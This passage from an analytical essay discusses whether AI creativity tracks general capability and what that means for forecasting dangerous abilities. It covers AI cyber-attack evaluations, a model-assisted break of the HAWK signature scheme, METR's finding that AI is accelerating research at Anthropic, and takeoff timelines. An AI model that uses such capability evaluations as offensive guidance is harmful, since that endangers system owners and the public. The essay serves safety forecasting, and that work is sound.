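A general index would probably have predicted that the newer models would do better, but not that they would succeed every time. After earlier tests, the institute concluded that cyber skills were increasingly a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. But it underestimated the pace. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling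 time to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then beat the projections. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

A gradual rise in general capability can produce a sudden jump from no successes to complete success. Suppose a break-in takes ten steps and a model has only one chance at each. If it succeeds at each step 60% of the time, it completes the whole attack 0.6% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the attack 60% of the time. Real agents can retry, but the gap is still large with one retry per step, when the chances become about 17% and 98%.

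Results from one of the AI Security Institute's easier networks fit this explanation. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute reports that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished the attack.

Tests by the security company Irregular also show a less abrupt change. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared how well that model and GPT-5.6 Sol found unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

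| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The Elite challenges may need a kind of inventiveness that general improvement has not provided, or they may just be harder. The labels match difficulty for models only imperfectly, since both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones.

The institute expects to test other companies' models, which would give more evidence on whether creativity is separable from general capability. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, eight points above GPT-6 Astra. If it failed at Zero Energy under the same conditions, the index would be a poor guide to this ability. If it succeeded, that would suggest any model with a high enough score can do the same.

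### An attack on a signature scheme

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that even quantum computers could not forge. It had survived two years of expert review, though nobody had deployed it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

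Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits, and breaking a key with n bits of strength takes about 2^n steps. Halving the strength from 128 bits to 64 would therefore cut the number of steps by a factor of 2^64, or about 18 billion billion.

The attack on HAWK is better evidence of inventiveness than Zero Energy. Reviewers would already have tried the standard attacks, so applying those in the usual way was probably not enough. The successful attack may still have combined known mathematics in a new way, and the researcher may have suggested where to look.

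Search probably helped too. The attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage, nearly 600 times the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's break-ins. Prices differ between models, but a cost this high suggests that Claude explored a large number of possibilities. Cryptanalysis suits search because a computer can quickly rule out many ideas that don't work.

The attack fits the view that inventiveness follows general capability, because it came from a general-purpose model that was also ahead in network attacks. But no index score could have predicted an attack on HAWK in particular, because that depended on an unknown weakness in HAWK as well as on the model's ability to find it. To measure how much general capability matters, researchers could give models with different index scores the same signature schemes and budget, then count the new attacks each one finds.

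### Faster AI research

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main public evidence of acceleration is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.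 METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Anthropic's policy has a related threshold called "dramatic acceleration". A model reaches it if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

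Doubling the rate of progress requires more than doubling researchers' output. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years of progress in one year would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which normally takes three years.

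Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that tripling the pace of algorithmic progress would take nine (3²) times as much labour in a simple model where researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. Allowing for uncertainty in the speed-up, Cotra gives a range of four to nine times.

Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had crossed it, based on expected progress rather than observations of current models. In a separate assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had found it plausible that the company's models crossed an early-warning threshold by July, but agreed that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

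The threshold measures speed, so a company could cross it without any new ideas from AI. Thousands of agents running ordinary experiments might be enough. This is plausible because models in *TasteVal* sped up machine-learning research using only components already in the literature. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement also includes a speed test. A model meets it if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

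New ideas may matter more for sustaining the acceleration. Cotra argues that faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI has to contribute more and more work just to maintain the pace. If known methods run out, further progress could depend on models' ability to find new directions. METR found no obvious bottleneck, but much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which provide little information about that ability.

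METR measured the acceleration with a version of this index, so the index can't independently predict it. Extending the index's earlier trend would also have missed the change. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the relevant capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Future changes may therefore be harder to detect.

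### Biology and persuasion

The distinction between known and novel threats may matter most in biology. A model could help a novice create a known threat through broad knowledge and clear explanations, so a rise in the general index should give some warning. The index is less reliable for novel threats, because creating them would require ideas that people can test only in a laboratory.

Slow testing limits what a large search can achieve. Claude agents found their new enzyme system in only 21 hours, but working out what it does takes laboratory work. Inventiveness and expert judgement therefore matter more in biology than in fields where a computer can reject thousands of bad ideas overnight. This could change if models learned to predict laboratory results accurately, because those predictions could be used to check ideas quickly. Biology has no public case comparable to HAWK that would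 show whether a model's general capability predicts its ability to devise something new and dangerous.

Persuasion is difficult to measure for a different reason. People who change their minds during a study may change them back a week later, and a message that persuades paid volunteers may not persuade a suspicious public. Google is concerned about models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, and tests for this in studies with human participants. OpenAI doesn't list persuasion among the capabilities it tracks or studies under its *Preparedness Framework*, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* includes harmful manipulation as a risk.

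Persuasion probably depends less on new ideas than the other dangers do, because familiar arguments can work well when a speaker adapts them to each listener. Varied output could still make a persuasion campaign harder to detect, since investigators could easily connect nearly identical messages sent to thousands of people. A different prompt can restore much of a model's variety, so a test that uses one plain request could underestimate this danger.

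## How forecasts change with the answer

People who forecast dangerous AI capabilities mostly extend trends in general scores. How well this works depends on how creativity relates to general capability. Four answers are plausible, and they lead to different forecasts.

### Four possible answers

| If creativity... | Forecasters should expect | They should track |
|---|---|---|
| follows general capability | New ideas soon after index scores rise | A general index |
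| is separate and lags | Skilled use of known methods, but few new ideas | Originality and choice of problems, tested directly |
| depends on a checker | New results in mathematics, software and cryptography long before biology | New checkers and the cost of large searches |
| needs a minimum of capability, then varies freely | Little below the minimum and large differences above it | How many models have passed the minimum, and how inventive each one is |

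Forecasting is easiest if creativity follows general capability. A forecaster can estimate the score on Epoch AI's capability index at which models could devise a new kind of attack, then extend the trend to estimate when they will reach it. Epoch AI designed the index so that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but other measures may not rise in proportion to it. For example, when the index was new, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of the software tasks that models could complete.

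If this answer is wrong, forecasters will overlook inventive models with middling scores. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field. The clearest evidence against the answer would be models that consistently differed in how many new, working ideas they found, even with the same index score, tools and budget.

If originality always trailed the index by a year, forecasters could simply add a year to their estimates. A growing lag would be a bigger problem, because companies could automate most ordinary research and still be waiting for new ideas. One sign to watch is whether models alter known methods or only combine them. In *TasteVal*, which tests how well models plan machine-learning experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn found an altered component in no more than one in 30 solutions from each model before GPT-5.6 Sol. They found no wholly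 new component, even among about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs.

Forecasters who wrongly expect creativity to lag behind general capability will dismiss a rising capability index and prepare too late. It would count against a lag if, soon after a jump in general capability, an AI system produced a concept that experts could not trace to earlier work.

If creativity depends on checkers, each field needs its own forecast, and a new simulator may matter more than a new model. Good predictions could also replace some checks. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 machine-learning experiments. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of simply guessing that the next score will equal the last one and the greatest accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030. Baig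 and colleagues, discussing their own benchmark of research judgement, predict that developers will create tests for easily checked kinds of research and improve their models on those, which would widen the difference between fields.

Relying on this answer risks false confidence about biology, where slow testing seems to offer some protection. If AI systems repeatedly succeeded in biology without a fast way to check their results, that would count against the answer. So would a weaker model's failure to match a stronger one after a much larger search with the same checker.

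The last answer resembles the threshold hypothesis about people, for which the evidence is weak, but it could still be true of AI. If it is, the number of models above the minimum matters more than the highest score. For example, if each of those models has a one in ten chance of being unusually inventive in some dangerous field, the chance that at least one is would be 65% with ten models and over 99% with fifty. But if capability keeps helping above the minimum, forecasters who treat all those models alike will underrate the most capable ones.

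One hypothesis is that creativity requires a minimum level of general capability but varies independently of it above that level. If inventiveness rose steadily with capability among the strongest models, that would count against the hypothesis. A weak correlation among them would not be enough to support it, because the strongest models span a narrow range of capability, which would weaken the correlation anyway. AlphaGo, which played inventive moves without general capability, is already a counterexample if the minimum is supposed to apply to specialised systems as well as language models.

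More than one answer may be right. Checkers could matter most in cryptography, for example, while persuasion follows general capability.

### How large the errors could be

A correlation can be turned into a rough margin of error. Suppose creativity and general capability both follow bell curves and have a correlation of r. After someone predicts each model's creativity from its capability, the spread of the prediction errors, in standard deviations of creativity, is

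spread = √(1 − r²)

The table compares a correlation of 0.62, which Beaty and colleagues found between their creativity score and MMLU-Pro, with a hypothetical correlation of 0.90. All the figures are illustrative.

| | r = 0.62 | r = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the errors | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Range that contains 80% of models | ±1.0 | ±0.56 |
| Expected lead of the most inventive of ten comparable models | 1.2 | 0.67 |
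| Chance that at least one of the ten is a full standard deviation above its prediction | 66% | 10% |

In a bell curve, 80% of cases lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean, so the range extends 1.28 times the spread on either side. The highest of ten random cases is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the next row.

If the creativity of the leading models rises by one standard deviation a year, an error of one standard deviation in the table puts a forecast off by one year. At a correlation of 0.62, a forecast based on general capability could easily be a year early or late. At 0.90, the margin is about seven months. Nobody has established how fast creativity is rising. If it rises by two standard deviations a year, these timing errors are half as large.

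The third row matters most for safety, because one unusually inventive model may be enough to cause harm. At a correlation of 0.62, the most inventive of ten models with the same general score would be over a year ahead of its prediction, even if the forecast were right about the typical model.

These margins may be too wide, because some of the spread comes from errors in the tests. The broader Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index also correlates more strongly with creativity than MMLU-Pro does (its rank correlation is 0.77), and using it would narrow the 80% range to about ±0.8. Ten versions of the same few models would also differ less than ten unrelated models.

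They may also be too narrow, because the creativity score averages many tasks, while a dangerous capability may depend on inventiveness in a single field, which is harder to predict.

### How abilities can appear without a new model

A forecaster can also be wrong because nobody has yet found a good way to bring out what a model can do. AI researchers call this work elicitation, and it includes choosing the prompt, the tools the model can use and the number of attempts it gets.

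Suppose a model finds a new kind of attack once in every 1,000 attempts. Evaluators who give it 20 attempts have a 2% chance of seeing a success, so they will probably conclude that it lacks the ability. If someone then finds a prompt that raises the success rate to one in 50, evaluators running the same test have a 33% chance of seeing a success. With the original prompt and 5,000 attempts, the chance is more than 99%. Either change could look like a sudden advance in AI to an outsider, although the model is the same.

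Creativity is probably easier to miss in this way than knowledge, because the typical answer is often right for an exam question but often the least original for a request for new ideas.

*Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) describes an ability that ordinary requests did not reveal. It collected 300 answers from GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to ten scenarios, each in two contexts. None contained what the paper calls a non-causal solution, but such solutions appeared when the researchers asked for them directly. This follow-up was informal and did not measure how often direct requests worked. Even if the 300 answers were independent, finding none would be compatible with a rate of up to about 1%, and a large search could easily find solutions that occur at that rate.

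Giving a model more time to think may help too. Jaffe and Sherburn changed the program that runs Claude Opus 5.0 so that, between experiments, the model had to keep working until it produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment finished. The model began to write down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would stop an experiment. Its experiments became about 1.38 times as efficient, equivalent to 1.4 months of progress at the recent rate, while the total cost rose by 53%. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.86 to 2.18, so the change may not have helped.

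Some changes in setup make little difference. Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well when it both planned the experiments and wrote the code as when a separate agent wrote the code. Tests may still understate what models could do with a larger budget, since Claude Opus 5.5 beat the human experts in *TasteVal* at an average cost of $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

To tell whether a new ability comes from better elicitation or a more capable model, evaluators can try the new elicitation method on an older model. If the older model also gains the ability, it probably had the ability all along, and forecasters should date the capability earlier. If only the new model succeeds, the advance is more likely to be real. This is a good reason to keep retesting models after release, since a company's decision that a model is safe depends on the methods its evaluators knew at the time.

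### Research taste in the AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, has distinguished competence from judgement in its work since it published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario's *Takeoff Forecast* defined a superhuman coder by its skill at "experiment implementation but not ideation/prioritization". A superhuman researcher would also need research taste and could come later.

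The group's newer model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), keeps this separation. It defines an automated coder as a system that can replace a leading company's whole coding staff. A superhuman AI researcher is defined as one that also matches the best human researcher's taste, so the company no longer needs human researchers.

Research taste strongly affects how fast progress is after machines take over the coding. Faster coding helps less and less because computing power limits experiments, while better taste gets more out of each one. But new ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones run out, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

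As an invented example, suppose each doubling of AI capability takes twice as much research effort as the last. If the first doubling also makes taste 2.5 times as good, the next one takes only 80% as long (2 / 2.5), and progress keeps accelerating, which the group calls a taste-only singularity. If taste becomes only 1.6 times as good, the next doubling takes 25% longer, and progress slows unless something else speeds it up.

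Until recently, the group had to rely mostly on judgement to estimate how fast taste improves. Jaffe and Sherburn put their measurement into the model. The settings that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, chose in August 2026 imply that taste doubles about every eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while *TasteVal* suggests it doubles every 4.6 points. With that one change, the probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

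This result assumes an answer to the question of separability, because the calculation has models' ability to choose problems, which *TasteVal* doesn't measure, improving as fast as their ability to plan experiments. Over a gain of 23 index points, a skill that doubles every 4.6 points becomes 32 times as good. If the ability to choose problems took twice as many points to double, it would become less than six times as good. Jaffe and Sherburn call their results naive extrapolations, not forecasts.

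They also tried an economic model of AI that improves itself. If AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, progress in algorithms sustains itself for most plausible values of the return on better researchers. If a third of the money still goes to people, progress sustains itself only for values in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. A modest lag in originality could therefore have a large effect if it meant companies still needed human researchers.

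### The November 2026 update

The group's forecast dates moved earlier throughout 2026. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports August medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland.

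The August update also introduced a simple way to forecast when AI will automate coding, based on how much it speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working at twice their normal speed, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to 20 times normal speed. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. The calculation does not forecast when AI will choose good research directions.

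In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher, the harder milestone, to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029.

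The main reason for the change was METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone accounts for a speed-up of 1.7 times. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model.

They then used several methods to predict when a superhuman researcher would arrive.

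| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in researchers' reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it appears, because the methods share much of their evidence and most assume that a recent trend will continue. Keeping only the simulations that match the speed-up makes the model consistent with the past, but the model still failed to predict that speed-up. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later.

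The underlying evidence is also hard to judge. METR says that much of the material Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about how to combine it. The public evidence concerns well-specified tasks. If creativity follows general capability, faster progress on such tasks is good evidence that research taste is improving too. But if creativity lags or depends on checkers, companies could automate coding on schedule and still wait much longer for a superhuman researcher.

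The forecast dates could also be too late. Companies can test many research ideas fairly quickly on small models, so a large search might make up for a lack of taste. But results from small models do not always hold for large ones, and companies can afford few experiments at full scale.

### Do benchmark gains foretell genuine creativity?

The same disagreement appears in public arguments about whether rising test scores mean that AI will soon have original ideas. Believers argue that a model that masters the component skills of research becomes more likely to do research. Sceptics reply that tests often leave out whatever makes the real work hard. They point to Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would soon make radiologists unnecessary, and to the fact that the number of radiologists was still growing almost ten years later.

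*My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptical essay from 2025, distinguishes "shallow thinking", such as recall and step-by-step logic, from "deep thinking", in which the unconscious mind makes new and useful connections. It argues that good jokes and brilliant ideas come from deep thinking, that language models are terrible at it, and that all their recent gains came from shallow thinking. If so, benchmark scores could rise for years without models getting any closer to producing original ideas.

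Most benchmarks give no extra credit for originality, which supports the argument. The essay also suggests that more computing power might not help, because a step-by-step method for writing good jokes would probably have to search through too many possibilities to finish in a reasonable time.

People who expected AI to overcome its supposed limits have the better record. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo describes the previous decade as "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome". This doesn't show that the next limit will fall too, but it is a reason to doubt unexplained claims that AI can never do something. Kokotajlo took two limits seriously, one in learning continuously on the job and the other in learning from as little data as people need. Kokotajlo's group also thinks that extending trends has probably worked better than intuition, though it uses judgement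 to adjust its models' results.

The events of 2026 are strong evidence against the sceptical essay's claim, at least in mathematics. Specialists described the quasi-Riemann proof as a set of hidden connections between existing ideas, which is close to the essay's description of deep thinking. The Navier–Stokes result showed that a very large search can finish in days if the models propose good enough candidates. A forecaster of dangerous capabilities needs to know whether a system will produce the new idea, even if a sceptic would say that a machine that tries thousands of routes is not thinking deeply, however good the final proof.

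Some sceptics made a narrower prediction, which has held up better. They accepted that AI might become very good at mathematical research but said this would reveal little about other fields, just as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, did not transform every other science. So far, no result in a field without quick checks is as clear as the proofs. The attack on HAWK extended the successes to cryptography, which also has quick checks.

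The believers' more precise predictions have a mixed record. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75%. By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Both findings can be true because the first covers progress on a range of measures and the second covers how much AI was speeding up research.

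The group also revised its forecasts in both directions. The model behind *AI 2027* gave medians of 2027 to 2028 for a superhuman coder. Its replacement in December 2025 gave 2032, mainly because of changes to the model rather than new evidence about AI. The acceleration in 2026 suggests that this revision went in the wrong direction. However, no company has yet announced a system that meets the group's definition, so neither forecast has been fully tested.

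Clearer predictions would make the next few years a better test. A sceptic and a believer could choose a field where ideas take a long time to test, such as experimental biology, and agree beforehand on who would judge the ideas, how much human help to allow and how to count the failures. Asking whether AI will show genuine creativity in at least one field by 2033 is less useful, because it has arguably already done so in mathematics.
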